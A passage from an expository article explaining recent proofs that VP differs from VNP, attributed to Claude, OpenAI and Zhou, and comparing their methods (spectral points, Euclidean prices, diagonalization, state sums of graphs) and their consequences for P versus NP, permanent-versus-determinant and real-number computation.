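Moving y and z slightly apart improves it. Let y = tu and z = −tu, where u is a unit vector and t is small. If both ends of an edge slide to y, one end is now closer to y and the other is farther away, and the two changes cancel to first order. The ends of a crossing edge slide to different points, so with the right sign of t both distances shrink.

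Suppose c edges cross the cut, and let u point equally along all c of their directions, with the signs chosen so that every crossing edge benefits. Each of them saves about 2t/√c, and together they save 2t√c. Allowing for the second-order error gives

price of T_A ≤ (2m − 2t√c + mt²) log q + 2t log r.

If r is much smaller than q^√c, this is clearly less than the measure of T. But the tensors T_A add up to T, so at least one of them must have nearly the same measure as T. Its rank must therefore be close to q^√c or larger. With 100 crossing edges, for example, it must be at least about q¹⁰.

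The edge ends stay in the same places for every A. Only y and z depend on the cut, and they appear only in the estimate, so one spectral point can control all the balanced cuts at once.

The number of tensors in the sum again adds a correction of k, the number of points in the graph, which becomes kδ before the prices are divided by δ. With t = √c/m, some T_A satisfies

log r ≥ (√c/2) log q − δkm/(2√c).

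On an expander with a fixed number of edges at each point, m is proportional to k, and c is at least a fixed fraction of k. The first term is then of order √k · log q or larger, and the second is at most of order δk^(3/2). The first term is larger if each label has somewhat more than δk bits. Since δ grows only about as fast as the square root of log k, the labels can be fairly short.

Each block of the state sum has n = q^d variables, where d is the number of edges at each point. The bound on r is therefore n raised to a power of order √k. The balanced decomposition gives the same bound on the circuit size, apart from a factor of about k². This bound is superpolynomial because k can grow.

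Perpendicular vectors are not the best choice for a complete graph, where the crossing edges can reinforce one another. Take perpendicular unit vectors f₁, ..., f_k, one for each point of the graph, and give the edge between i and j the direction (fᵢ − fⱼ)/√2. If the smaller side of the cut has s points, √c becomes √(k · s(k − s)/2). With s equal to k/3 rounded up, this matches the value Zhou gives as the best for this method. Expressed as powers of the block size n, the results are:

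| Points k | Rank of T across its weakest balanced cut | Rank that some T_A must have |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | n^2.9 | n^1.26 |
| 100 | n^22.7 | n^3.38 |
| 1,000 | n^222.7 | n^10.56 |

The middle column shows what the proof could use if every T_A had the same cut. Allowing different cuts reduces the exponent from order k to order √k. For circuits, k = 12 gives only a small improvement on the trivial bound n, but the exponent grows without limit as k increases.

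### A dichotomy between hardness and algorithms

OpenAI published the geometric construction on 24 November, the day after Claude's paper appeared. An argument without these Euclidean prices can't assume that a suitable spectral point exists. That may be why Claude's proof divides into cases, while Zhou's rank argument needs only one.

Zhou also describes an open question for which one answer leads to hardness and the other to algorithms. It concerns families of graphs in which every point has the same bounded number of edges. Any placement of a graph's points in a space gives two averages, the average squared distance between all pairs of points and the average squared distance along the edges. The question is whether, for some family with ever more points, the first average is always at most a fixed multiple of the second, in every space that carries prices for tensors.

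A cycle fails this test. For 100 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the average squared distance is about 2.02 over all pairs and about 0.004 between neighbours. The ratio is more than 500 and grows with the number of points. Expanders pass the test in Euclidean space, but the spaces that carry tensor prices also include the tripod and much stranger ones, where points can spread out in more ways.

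The hypothesis that no family passes in every space is called "no ports". If it is true, the hardest tensors of order k with dimension n have an asymptotic circuit size of n to a power of order k/√(log k). That would close the gap in the exponent between this upper bound and the lower bound of order √k.

If the hypothesis is false over a field of characteristic zero, there is a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem. For some ε > 0, it solves instances with v variables in time 2^(O(v^(1−ε))) times a polynomial in the input length.

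Zhou doesn't need to know which case is true, because the √k bound holds in both. But a proof that splits into cases must also reach a lower bound in the case where computations are efficient. Diagonalization can provide this kind of lower bound, and Claude's proof uses it in one of its cases.

### Diagonalization by elimination

Georg Cantor introduced diagonalization in 1891 to prove that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list, he changed the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. The changed digits form a sequence that differs from every entry on the list.

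The same idea can rule out many circuits at a time. Consider circuits with 20 variables and at most 100 operations over the two-element field. Each operation is an addition or a multiplication, and its two inputs come from at most 122 candidates: the 20 variables, the constants 0 and 1, and earlier results. So there are at most (2 · 122²)¹⁰⁰ < 2¹⁴⁸⁷ such circuits.

To build a polynomial that none of the circuits computes, pick a first monomial and find its coefficient in each circuit's output. In the new polynomial, give that monomial whichever coefficient, 0 or 1, occurs less often. This eliminates at least half of the circuits. Repeat with a second monomial and the circuits that remain. After 1,487 monomials, no circuits are left. If the other coefficients are all 0, the polynomial has at most 1,487 terms, so about 30,000 operations are enough to compute it, but 100 are not.

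Over an infinite field there are infinitely many circuits, so the proof compares dimensions instead of counting circuits, as in Raz's work on elusive functions. A circuit with s operations has at most 2s inputs to its gates, so it uses at most 2s constants. Each of the finitely many circuit layouts therefore gives a surface of dimension at most 2s. If the polynomials have M coefficients and 2s is less than M, these surfaces can't cover the whole space of polynomials, so some polynomial needs at least M/2 operations. For example, polynomials in 20 variables, with no variable squared, have 2²⁰ coefficients, so some polynomial needs at least 524,288 operations.

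This method easily produces hard polynomials, but they are not yet useful for separating VP from VNP. For any fixed k, it gives a family that circuits of size nᵏ can't compute. But each polynomial in the family has only polynomially many terms, so slightly larger circuits can compute it by adding up the terms, which puts the family in VP.

### Why the hard polynomial has to be explicit

For a single family to be outside VP, it must not be computable by circuits of size nᵏ for any k. One could try to rule out all circuits of size n^(log n) instead. The elimination would then have to fix a number of coefficients that grows faster than any polynomial in n, so a small circuit may not be able to output them all.

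A polynomial in VNP can have that many terms, but it needs a short rule for its coefficients. Suppose r(e) is a polynomial in VP that gives the coefficient of the monomial containing exactly the variables xᵢ with eᵢ = 1. Then

f(x) = Σ r(e) · (e₁x₁ + 1 − e₁)···(eₘxₘ + 1 − eₘ), with the sum over all e in {0,1}ᵐ,

is in VNP. For example, with two variables and r(e) = e₁ + e₂, the sum is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂.

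The dimension argument can't find a hard polynomial among those produced by short rules. A rule with p operations has at most 2p constants, so all the polynomials that such rules produce lie on finitely many surfaces of dimension at most 2p. Circuits with more than 2p constants form a family that is at least as large, so comparing dimensions doesn't show that any of these polynomials lacks such a circuit. A random choice of coefficients gives a hard polynomial, but no short rule produces it.

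The elimination procedure gives a rule, because each coefficient depends on how many of the remaining circuits have coefficient 0 and how many have 1. Sums over 0/1 variables are well suited to this kind of counting. But the sum runs over descriptions of circuits, and a circuit of size n^(log n) has a description longer than any polynomial in n. VNP allows only polynomially many summed bits, so the resulting family isn't automatically in VNP.

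Even finding one coefficient of a circuit's output can be as hard as computing a permanent. For the table with rows 1 2 and 3 4,

(x + 2y)(3x + 4y) = 3x² + 10xy + 8y²,

and the coefficient of xy is the permanent, 10. The same works for every size: multiply one linear expression for each row, and look at the coefficient of the product of all the column variables.

If the permanent had small circuits, much of this work would take little computation. As Fortnow recalls, Seinosuke Toda proved that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting, and therefore to the permanent. The hierarchy includes questions such as whether there is a polynomial that no circuit of a given size computes, as long as the polynomials and circuits have short descriptions. Small circuits for the permanent would therefore make it easier to search for a hard polynomial.

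By itself, this doesn't lead to a contradiction. Describing a circuit of size s takes about 2s log s bits when s is much larger than the number of variables. Even if counting over those bits needed only a permanent with about that many rows, and an n × n permanent took nᵃ operations for some a > 1, the search would take about (2s log s)ᵃ operations, which is more than s. The polynomial was built so that no circuit of size s computes it, but a larger circuit still can.

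The second case therefore has to provide an additional saving. This saving could give the hard polynomial a smaller circuit than it was supposed to require, which is a contradiction. Or it could shorten the rule enough to put the polynomial in VNP, which gives a hard family directly.

Conversions between tensors are a plausible source of such savings, because one tensor can be converted into many others. Zhou uses the example of the state sum of the complete graph with k points and n² labels on each edge. For every tensor T of order k whose legs have dimension at most n, the kth Kronecker power of T is a restriction of this one state sum. Choosing different linear maps on the legs gives the powers of different tensors T.

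Universality also shows that a tensor's asymptotic circuit size can be far smaller than the number of operations the tensor itself needs. A tensor of order k with dimension n has nᵏ entries, and by the dimension argument some such tensors need at least nᵏ/2 operations. But Zhou proves that their asymptotic circuit size is at most n to a power of order k/√(log k), which is far smaller for large k. These bounds are consistent because the Nth Kronecker power has n^(kN) entries but depends only on the nᵏ entries of the original tensor. A diagonalization that uses Strassen's theory therefore needs savings that apply to the polynomial it builds, not just to large Kronecker powers of it.

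### Where an exponent of 4/3 can come from

The theorem holds in both cases, so its bound can be no larger than the weaker of their two bounds. The published summaries by Fortnow and Faisal give the resulting exponent, 4/3, without deriving it.

State sums do show how fractional exponents arise. Suppose a proof gives a lower bound of n to the power k^a for tensors of order k, and the labels must be long enough that log n is about k^b. The logarithm of the circuit size is then at least k^a · log n, which is about

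(log n)^(1 + a/b).

The final exponent alone doesn't determine a and b, because an exponent of 4/3 requires only that a/b = 1/3. A lower bound with √k in the exponent gives 4/3 if log n has to be about k^(3/2), and a weaker bound, with the cube root of k, gives 4/3 if log n can be as small as k.

The Euclidean argument gives an exponent above 4/3, so 4/3 is not a natural limit for state sums. The argument's lower bound has √k in the exponent, so a is 1/2. On expanders, log n needs to be only slightly larger than k, so b is almost 1. The resulting exponent is slightly below 3/2 because δ grows with the number of edges.

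When k is at most log n, the exponent of log n in the logarithm of the lower bound cannot exceed 2. This is because a circuit can write out all n^(k/2) products of the state sum, and the logarithm of its size is about (k/2) log n, which is at most (log n)²/2. Proving an exponential lower bound for the permanent would require many more than log n legs, or a different hard family.

### How the argument avoids the earlier barriers

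The known limits of rank methods concern tensor rank, Waring rank and relative rank across one cut, so they don't apply to this kind of measure. The price argument still uses ranks, but each T_A has its own cut, and a common spectral point makes the bounds comparable.

Diagonalization has a different weakness, which is that it hardly depends on what the gates do. The elimination procedure would work equally well if circuits also had a gate that computes a permanent in one step. It would have slightly more circuits to eliminate, but still finitely many over the two-element field. However, the permanent would then have very small circuits, so a proof that it is hard must include some step that fails when this gate is added.

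The balanced decomposition is such a step, because it relies on every gate being an addition or a multiplication. A permanent gate's output is neither a sum nor a product of a few earlier results, so the decomposition can't continue there. A proof that combines diagonalization with facts about tensors can avoid the weakness in the same way, if those facts depend on how circuits add and multiply.

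The algebraic natural-proofs barrier applies only to proofs that supply an easily computed test polynomial Q. Claude's bound also holds for approximating circuits, so some test Q exists for the permanent, but it may not be easy to compute. The Euclidean argument never constructs a Q, because it compares complexities. Diagonalization doesn't need one either, because it builds a polynomial that differs from those that small circuits compute.

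It was also unclear how far the barrier reaches. *On the Existence of Algebraic Natural Proofs* (2020) shows that easily computed tests exist for polynomials in VP whose coefficients are small whole numbers. The same paper proves a similar result for VNP. The permanent is in VNP and its coefficients are all 0 or 1, so a test that is zero for all such polynomials in VNP is also zero for the permanent. Finding an easy test is therefore not enough to separate the classes.

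The paper also proves, in the other direction, that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, no easily computed test is zero for all of VNP. Claude's theorem doesn't establish that condition, because its bound of 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) is far below exponential.

### Which polynomial is hard?

A proof with two cases may give two candidates for the hard family. The rank argument could show that state sums on expanders are hard, while the diagonalization could produce a polynomial that depends on the circuits that must fail to compute it. Without knowing which case holds, we can't tell which candidate is hard.

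If both candidates would be in VNP, then the permanent is hard whichever candidate is hard, because it is VNP-complete, except in characteristic two, where the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial takes its place. If one case leads to a contradiction, it cannot occur, and the other case supplies the hard family.

The theorem also holds for every large n. If the condition that separates the two cases depends on n, one case might apply at some sizes and the other at the rest. Each case would then have to give the bound at essentially every large size where it applies, so a diagonalization that succeeded only at infinitely many sizes would not be enough.

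## How do the other proofs of the theorem differ?

Less than four hours after Claude's paper appeared, OpenAI published *VP and VNP are different*, which proves the same theorem with a slightly smaller bound. The next day it released another proof with a much larger bound. Zhou's paper, first posted on 28 November 2026, proves the theorem by turning circuit size into a question about distances between points.

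### OpenAI's first proof

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's first lower bound for the permanent of an n × n table was 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)), while Claude's was 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). Both bounds grow faster than every fixed power of n, so either is enough to prove the conjecture.

In the Czech news item *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, miho writes that the two companies worked independently. The different exponents are consistent with this, but the papers share some recent background, since Claude's cites an OpenAI manuscript.

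Reports differ on how similar the methods are. 新智元 writes that the two companies took different routes, while 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, thinks the techniques look similar, based on "what little I understand so far". He describes both proofs as a difficult "compression" or "shortening" followed by a diagonalization.

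Compression can supply the extra saving that diagonalization needs. If small circuits for the permanent let us shorten the circuit for the diagonalized polynomial enough, that polynomial would have a circuit that the diagonalization ruled out, which is a contradiction.

Aaronson's description doesn't quite match Fortnow's, in which diagonalization handles only one of the two cases in Claude's proof. Both could be right if the compression is available only in that case.

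OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version. 新智元 puts it at about 440,000 lines, six times as many as Claude's.

### A stronger bound the next day

On 24 November OpenAI released seven more manuscripts, on subjects that include matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms and integer multiplication. One of them, *Circuit lower bounds for Hamiltonian cycle and the permanent*, raises the lower bound to

2^(c(log n)²/(log log n)²)

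for some constant c > 0. Zhou reports that it holds for Hamiltonian cycle polynomials over every field and for permanents whenever the characteristic is not two.

With every constant set to one, the three bounds for the permanent compare as follows:

| Proof | Logarithm of the bound | log n = 256 | log n = 4,096 | log n = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 23 November | (log n)^(5/4) | n⁴ | n⁸ | n¹⁶ |
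| Claude, 23 November | (log n)^(4/3) | n^6.3 | n¹⁶ | n⁴⁰ |
| OpenAI, 24 November | (log n)²/(log log n)² | n⁴ | n²⁸ | n²⁵⁶ |

For log n = 4,096, for example, log log n is 12, and 4,096/12² is about 28. The newer bound overtakes Claude's only when the table has about 2^982 rows, but the gap then grows quickly. The true constants are unknown and could move the crossing point far in either direction.

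The new bound also implies a stronger one for determinants. By the same conversion as before, a table whose determinant equals the n × n permanent needs at least about 2^((c/4)(log n)²/(log log n)²) rows.

State sums with at most log n legs can't give an exponent above 2, and OpenAI's newer bound falls short of that limit only by a factor of (log log n)².

Zhou lists another of the seven manuscripts, *Paths, trees and grids separate Valiant's hierarchy*, among the separations that use state sums of graphs. A balanced cut of a path, whose state sum is a product of matrices, needs to cross only one edge, while a balanced cut of the earlier 100 × 100 grid has to cross about 100.

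### Prices from distances

Zhou takes the geometry from two of OpenAI's manuscripts from 24 November, *Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors* and *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*. They start from the fact that the weight of an edge behaves like a distance.

Suppose that legs x and y share one label, and that y and z share another. The two edges together have the polynomial

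(x₀y₀ + x₁y₁)(y′₀z₀ + y′₁z₁).

Replacing each product yᵢy′ⱼ with 1 if i = j and with 0 otherwise is a linear map on the leg y, and it leaves x₀z₀ + x₁z₁, which is an edge between x and z. Since a restriction can't raise the weight, the weight of the edge from x to z is at most the sum of the other two weights. This is the triangle inequality.

Every spectral point therefore determines distances between the legs. Constructing a spectral point from a table of distances is much harder, because the table gives values for edges, while a spectral point must assign a value to every tensor, including tensors that aren't built from shared labels. The circuit argument requires this generality because the tensors T_A in the balanced decomposition can be any tensors with low rank across their own cuts.

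OpenAI found spaces that give such a complete set of values. Once the legs have positions, the space assigns a value to every tensor, and legs at the same position count as a single leg. Dividing all the values by δ, as before, gives a spectral point. Zhou notes that any arrangement of the legs works unless they are all at the same position.

Ordinary Euclidean space has such prices in every dimension. So do some CAT(0) spaces, which have nonpositive curvature, meaning that a triangle is never fatter than a flat triangle with the same side lengths. One example is the tripod, whose triangles are so thin that their sides partly coincide. OpenAI proved that every spectral point comes from an arrangement in some space of this kind, so a geometric search for spectral points doesn't miss any.

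In this geometry, moving the legs can also gradually change one spectral point into another. Zhou uses such movements to prove that the asymptotic spectrum is connected over every field, which Vrana and Zuiddam had already proved over the complex numbers. A tensor's values therefore have no gaps. For example, the triangle with two labels per edge takes every value from 4 to 2^(9/4) (about 4.76) at some spectral point.

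The matrix multiplication exponent required the tripod, but Zhou's circuit bound needs nothing beyond Euclidean space, though it uses many dimensions.

### A unit vector on every edge

In Zhou's bound, as in the earlier estimate, the two ends of each edge are at opposite unit vectors, v and −v. For a balanced cut with the legs in A on one side, let L be the length of the sum of the vectors of all edges that cross the cut, each pointed towards its end in A.

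With perpendicular vectors and c crossing edges, L is √c. For other vectors, L simply takes the place of √c in the estimate. Letting the shift t shrink to zero then shows that, with q labels on each edge, some T_A whose rank across its own cut is r satisfies

log r ≥ L log q,

apart from a correction for the number of tensors T_A, which becomes negligible for long labels. Its rank is therefore about q^L or more. We don't know which T_A this is, so the proof can rely only on the cut with the smallest L. That smallest length is a lower bound on the circuit exponent, the power of q that describes how circuit size grows as the labels get longer.

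The remaining problem is purely geometric, which is to choose the vectors so that their sum is long for every balanced cut. The complete graph with nine points has 36 edges, and a cut with three points on one side and six on the other crosses 18 of them. If all the vectors are perpendicular, L is √18, or about 4.2. This is too small to be useful, because each point has 8 edges and therefore q⁸ variables, so any circuit needs a size of about q⁸ to use them all.

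If all 18 vectors across the cut around points 1, 2 and 3 pointed the same way, they would do much better there, giving L = 18. But the same vectors also have to work for the cut around points 1, 4 and 5. Eight edges cross both cuts, and in the second cut four of their vectors count with a plus sign and four with a minus sign, so they cancel. Ten other edges cross the second cut, and even if their vectors are perpendicular, L is only √10, or about 3.2.

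A compromise treats all the points alike. Take nine perpendicular unit vectors f₁, ..., f₉ and give the edge between i and j the vector (fᵢ − fⱼ)/√2. With three points in A, each of their three vectors appears six times with a plus sign, and each of the other six vectors appears three times with a minus sign. The squared length is

L² = (3 · 6² + 6 · 3²)/2 = 81,

so L = 9. The other balanced cuts, with four points on one side and five on the other, give about 9.5. The circuit exponent of this graph is therefore at least 9, compared with 8 from counting variables.

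For k points, the same calculation gives a circuit exponent of at least

√(k · s(k − s)/2),

where s is k/3 rounded up. Counting variables gives k − 1, and the new bound first exceeds this at k = 7, where it is about 6.5 against 6.

With 300 points, s is 100 and the bound is √3,000,000, or about 1,732, compared with 299. The rank exponent of the same graph is 300²/4 = 22,500. The true circuit exponent lies between the bound and the rank exponent. Zhou proves that for large k it is at most of order k²/√(log k), which is somewhat below the rank exponent.

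### From fixed graphs to a hard family

These bounds apply to one graph at a time, but proving VP ≠ VNP from them takes little more. When the bound is written as a power of the block size, the exponent exceeds 10 for 1,000 points, as the earlier table showed, and 100 for 90,000 points.

So for every fixed power, the state sum of some complete graph requires larger circuits. One can arrange such graphs in a sequence, each with labels long enough for its bound to take effect. No fixed power bounds the circuit size across the whole sequence, so the sequence is not in VP. It is in VNP because all the state sums have the short descriptions that VNP requires. This argument doesn't establish how fast the circuit size grows.

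To get a rate, we have to know how long the labels must be. The number of tensors T_A again adds kδ to the estimate. If the graph has m edges, choosing the best shift t gives

log r ≥ L log q − √(mkδ log q).

The right side is positive once log q exceeds mkδ/L². This requires labels of about 39 bits for 100 points and about 52 bits for 1,000 points, because the penalty δ for a shared bit rises only from about 8.9 to 11.5. In general δ grows like √(log k), so labels need only about a constant times √(log k) bits.

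Let N be the total number of variables. Each point has k − 1 labels, so log N is of order k√(log k). The length L is about k^(3/2)/3, which makes the logarithm of the circuit size at least of order k^(3/2)√(log k). In terms of N, this is Zhou's bound:

2^(c(log N)^(3/2)/(log log N)^(1/4)).

Expanders give a bound of the same order. Their labels must be about k times as long, but each point has only a few labels, so the number of variables is similar.

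Zhou's lower bound also holds for approximating circuits, even if they produce unwanted terms of a different degree from the target. For example, if the target is xy, a circuit that computes xy + x would count, because xy has degree 2 and the extra term has degree 1.

The bound can't go directly into the table above because N counts the variables of a sum over labels, while n in the table is the number of rows of a permanent. With the constant set to one, the bound is about N³⁴ at log N = 4,096. It carries over to a permanent with n = Nᵃ rows for some fixed a, which divides the constant by about a^(3/2), or almost 23 if a were 8. The exponent 3/2 stays the same, up to the small log log factor, so for large enough n Zhou's bound lies above Claude's and below OpenAI's from 24 November.

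### What each proof does without

Zhou's proof needs neither a two-case split nor diagonalization. The positions of the edge ends are known in advance, so the proof has its spectral point from the start. The hard polynomial is also explicit. It is the state sum of a complete graph, and its formula is the same over every field. Characteristic two matters only at the end, when the proof transfers the bound to the permanent or the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial.

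Claude's proof needs diagonalization for one of its cases, but it does without the Euclidean prices.

All of these proofs use state sums of graphs, and Zhou says the main difficulty in each is controlling many different cuts at once. None of them follows geometric complexity theory, whose original goal was to separate the permanent from the determinant. Aaronson notes that both papers of 23 November reach that separation more directly.

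The proofs differ in how they avoid the natural-proofs barrier. Aaronson thinks diagonalization should let the papers of 23 November avoid it. That can't explain Zhou's proof, which doesn't use diagonalization. But the barrier applies only to tests that are easy to compute, and Zhou's argument doesn't require a spectral point's value to be easy to compute for an arbitrary tensor.

Zhou's paper isn't independent confirmation of the theorem, because it uses OpenAI's Euclidean prices and a mistake in their construction would affect Zhou's proof too. Before 23 November, Zhou had OpenAI's models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra look for a spectral point that would prove ω > 2, but they didn't find one. Zhou studied OpenAI's new manuscripts on 25 November and had GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol apply the manuscripts' methods to the earlier questions. The models quickly solved several of them, and GPT-6.2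 Sol wrote the paper under Zhou's instructions.

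## What follows for P versus NP and for other open problems?

P versus NP is about problems on strings of bits. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 people takes 44,850 look-ups, but nobody knows how to find such a list much faster than by trying every group of 300.

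Claude's theorem applies to circuits that only add and multiply and that have to produce an exact polynomial. An algorithm that works with bits doesn't have these restrictions, so the theorem doesn't prove that such a search must be slow.

### The right polynomial and the right values

The difference is easiest to see over the two-element field, where both kinds of circuit use the same operations. Addition is exclusive-or, multiplication is AND, and 1 + x is NOT x. Any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates therefore becomes an arithmetic circuit at most three times as large.

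The theorem also covers this field, so no small arithmetic circuit computes the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over it. If the variables record which edges a graph has, the polynomial equals 1 when the number of Hamiltonian cycles is odd and 0 when it is even. The theorem does not rule out a small Boolean circuit that determines whether this number is odd or even.

But a Boolean circuit only needs the right values. Take

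(x + y)(y + 1) = xy + x + y² + y.

For bits, y² = y, so the last two terms cancel and the product on the left has the same values as xy + x. A Boolean circuit may therefore compute the product by computing xy + x, but an arithmetic circuit that does so produces the wrong polynomial. Similarly, the theorem doesn't rule out a small Boolean circuit that computes the parity of the number of tours but, when read as an arithmetic circuit, produces a polynomial other than the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial.

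The theorem shows that no efficient, general method can replace every power of a variable with the variable itself, which would be the obvious repair. Suppose such a method existed, and apply it to the polynomial g(x, e) in a VNP sum over the two-element field. When we sum the result over all settings of the bits e, any term that lacks one of the bits occurs an even number of times and cancels, so the sum is the coefficient of e₁···eₘ. A circuit can extract this coefficient efficiently because no other term has as high a degree in the bits. Every VNP sum would then have a small circuit, so VP would equal VNP.

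The balanced decomposition also depends on exact polynomials, because it discards every term with x². In a Boolean circuit x² is the same as x, so a discarded term may be part of the answer.

### The Boolean analogue

In Computational Complexity, Fortnow says that the Boolean analogue of VP ≠ VNP is that some #P functions can't be computed by Boolean circuits of polynomial size and depth O((log n)²), even if the circuits for different input lengths are unrelated. #P is the class of functions that count the solutions of an NP problem, and the permanent of a table of 0s and 1s is one of the hardest of them.

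Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The limit exists because every VP circuit can be converted into one of polynomial size and depth O((log n)²). For n = 1,024, (log n)² is 100, whereas a circuit with n² gates could have a path of about a million gates.

Proving the analogue would be a major result, but the analogue is weaker than the statement that NP has no polynomial-size circuits. A circuit that counts solutions also shows whether any exist, so if NP has no such circuits, neither does #P. But counting might require deep circuits even if finding a solution were easy, so the analogue would not rule out P = NP.

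Claude's theorem doesn't even imply the Boolean analogue, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. Fortnow illustrates this with two tests: whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, and whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output 1.

We can quickly test whether a VP circuit computes the zero polynomial by evaluating it at random inputs. If each variable takes a random value from a set of m numbers, a nonzero polynomial of degree d evaluates to zero with probability at most d/m. For example, the product of 100 variables has degree 100. With values from 0 to 9,999, the chance of getting zero is at most 1%, and the chance of getting zero in three independent trials is at most one in a million.

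The AND of 100 bits looks almost the same, but it is 1 for only one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so random guessing will almost certainly miss that input. When an AND of several ORs has only one solution, it can be much harder to find. Deciding whether such a circuit has a solution is NP-complete, so a fast method for doing this would prove P = NP.

The best lower bounds for Boolean circuits are far smaller than Claude's. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) report in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* that the record for functions in P is about 3.5n gates, or 3.5 million for a million input bits. Even for functions computed by exponential-time algorithms that can call on a solver for NP problems, the best bound is of order n√(log n).

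Zhou recovers Weis's bound for Boolean circuits, which grows faster than n, and extends it to particular encodings of satisfiability. A proof of P ≠ NP by circuit size would need a bound that grows faster than every power of n.

### Implications that run the other way

Mathematicians have proved that some forms of Boolean hardness imply algebraic hardness. Bürgisser (2026) reviews several of these results in *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz Implies Algebraic Hardness of Permanent*. For example, if some #P function has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, then the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits that use only the constants 0 and 1.

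To see why, suppose the permanent does have such circuits. The permanent of an n-row table of 0s and 1s is at most n!, so running the circuit modulo a prime larger than n! gives the exact value. For n = 30, the numbers then have about 108 bits, and small Boolean circuits can add and multiply them. The permanent would therefore have small Boolean circuits, and so would every other #P function.

This argument fails if the circuit uses constants such as π, which have no remainder modulo a prime. In 2000, Bürgisser proved, assuming the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, that the implication still holds for circuits with arbitrary complex constants. Anthropic has since proved this hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though arguments of this kind usually need a version for all number fields.

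Claude's theorem proves the conclusion of these implications, which says nothing about whether their Boolean premise is true.

The theorem also closes one route to Boolean lower bounds. Earlier in November 2026, Chukhin and colleagues proved that at least one of two statements holds:

- Some problem in NE, whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time 2^(O(n)), needs Boolean circuits of nearly the largest possible size, 2ⁿ/(2n).
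- VP ≠ VNP for circuits over the integers that use only the constants 1 and −1.

Chukhin and colleagues show that if the statement about the integers were false, then for every k some problem in NP would need circuits larger than nᵏ. They also show that VP ≠ VNP over any single field implies the statement. Claude's theorem therefore makes the statement true, so their result no longer gives a Boolean lower bound.

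A 2004 theorem by Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo has the same structure. It shows that if a sufficiently fast algorithm can test, without randomness, whether an arithmetic circuit computes the zero polynomial, then either a Boolean lower bound holds or the permanent requires arithmetic circuits of superpolynomial size. We now know that the permanent requires such circuits, so we can no longer use this theorem to derive a Boolean lower bound from a faster test.

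### Writing the permanent as a determinant

Claude's theorem settles the central question of geometric complexity theory, because it implies that the permanent cannot be written as a determinant of polynomial size.

For n = 2, changing one sign is enough to write the permanent as a determinant. The permanent of the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, which is the determinant of the table with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). For general n, the best known construction, due to Bruno Grenet, needs 2ⁿ − 1 rows, which is more than a billion for n = 30 (Akhmejanov 2014, *Permanents*).

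Grenet's construction has a point for each set of columns of the original table. A path starts at the empty set and adds one column at each step. If the ith step adds column j, the path picks up the entry xᵢⱼ. A path to the full set therefore picks up one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, as in each product in the permanent. Merging the empty set with the full set turns these paths into closed loops and leaves 2ⁿ − 1 points. The loops all have n steps, so they have the same sign in the determinant.

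Guo cites a September 2026 OpenAI manuscript that raised the lower bound from quadratic to cubic. The cubic bound also covers limits of determinants. Claude's theorem now implies a superpolynomial lower bound, but this is still far below Grenet's upper bound of 2ⁿ − 1, so the true size remains unknown.

### Computing with exact numbers

The theorem also has consequences for machines that calculate with exact real or complex numbers. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale introduced this model in 1989. Each addition, multiplication or test takes one step, however many digits the numbers have. The model has its own versions of P and NP.

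Over the complex numbers, the standard hard problem in NP is the Nullstellensatz problem, which is deciding whether given polynomial equations have a common solution. It includes ordinary satisfiability, because the equation x² − x = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and the condition "x or not y" can be written as (1 − x)y = 0.

Bürgisser proves that if this problem is hard for the Blum–Shub–Smale model, then the permanent is hard for arithmetic circuits. The result holds when both models use only the constants 0 and 1. As with the Boolean implications, the hypothesis is still open, and Claude's theorem has proved the conclusion.

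Bürgisser conjectured a converse, that if small circuits can't even approximate all VNP polynomials over the complex numbers, then P ≠ NP for complex-number computation with arbitrary constants and a separate circuit for each input size. Claude's bound also covers circuits that only approximate the polynomials, so this condition holds. A proof of the conjecture would therefore separate P from NP in this setting.

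One step towards it concerns the resultant, a polynomial in the coefficients of n homogeneous equations in n unknowns. It is zero exactly when the equations have a common solution other than all zeros. For ax + by = 0 and cx + dy = 0, the resultant is ad − bc. Bürgisser cites a 2026 result that polynomial-size circuits for the resultants of quadratic equations would imply VP = VNP over the complex numbers, so Claude's theorem rules out such circuits.

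This doesn't yet prove that the Nullstellensatz problem is hard, because a machine only has to decide whether the resultant is zero. On almost all inputs, the machine's tests have the same outcomes. To recognize inputs whose resultant is zero, it must test a polynomial that is zero on all or nearly all of those inputs. Any such polynomial is a multiple of the resultant, and some multiple might have a small circuit even though the resultant doesn't. Extending the 2026 result to all nonzero multiples would prove the conjecture.

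*bss-permanent-separations*, by the GitHub user samueleverett01, lists three separations over the real numbers. Each separates a class from PAR_ℝ, the class of problems that exponentially many real-number processors can solve together in polynomial time. One is NP_ℝ ≠ PAR_ℝ, where NP_ℝ is the real-number version of NP. Another separates the second level of the real polynomial hierarchy from PAR_ℝ. AI wrote most of the work, which includes a Lean version.

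The project's description gives the method only as "via the permanent", but a natural way to connect NP_ℝ with Claude's bound is through the problem of deciding whether a number y is the permanent of a table x. Parallel processors can compute all n! products at once and add them in pairs, so this problem is in PAR_ℝ. If it were also in NP_ℝ, a short list of extra real numbers and a small set of equations would be enough to verify y.

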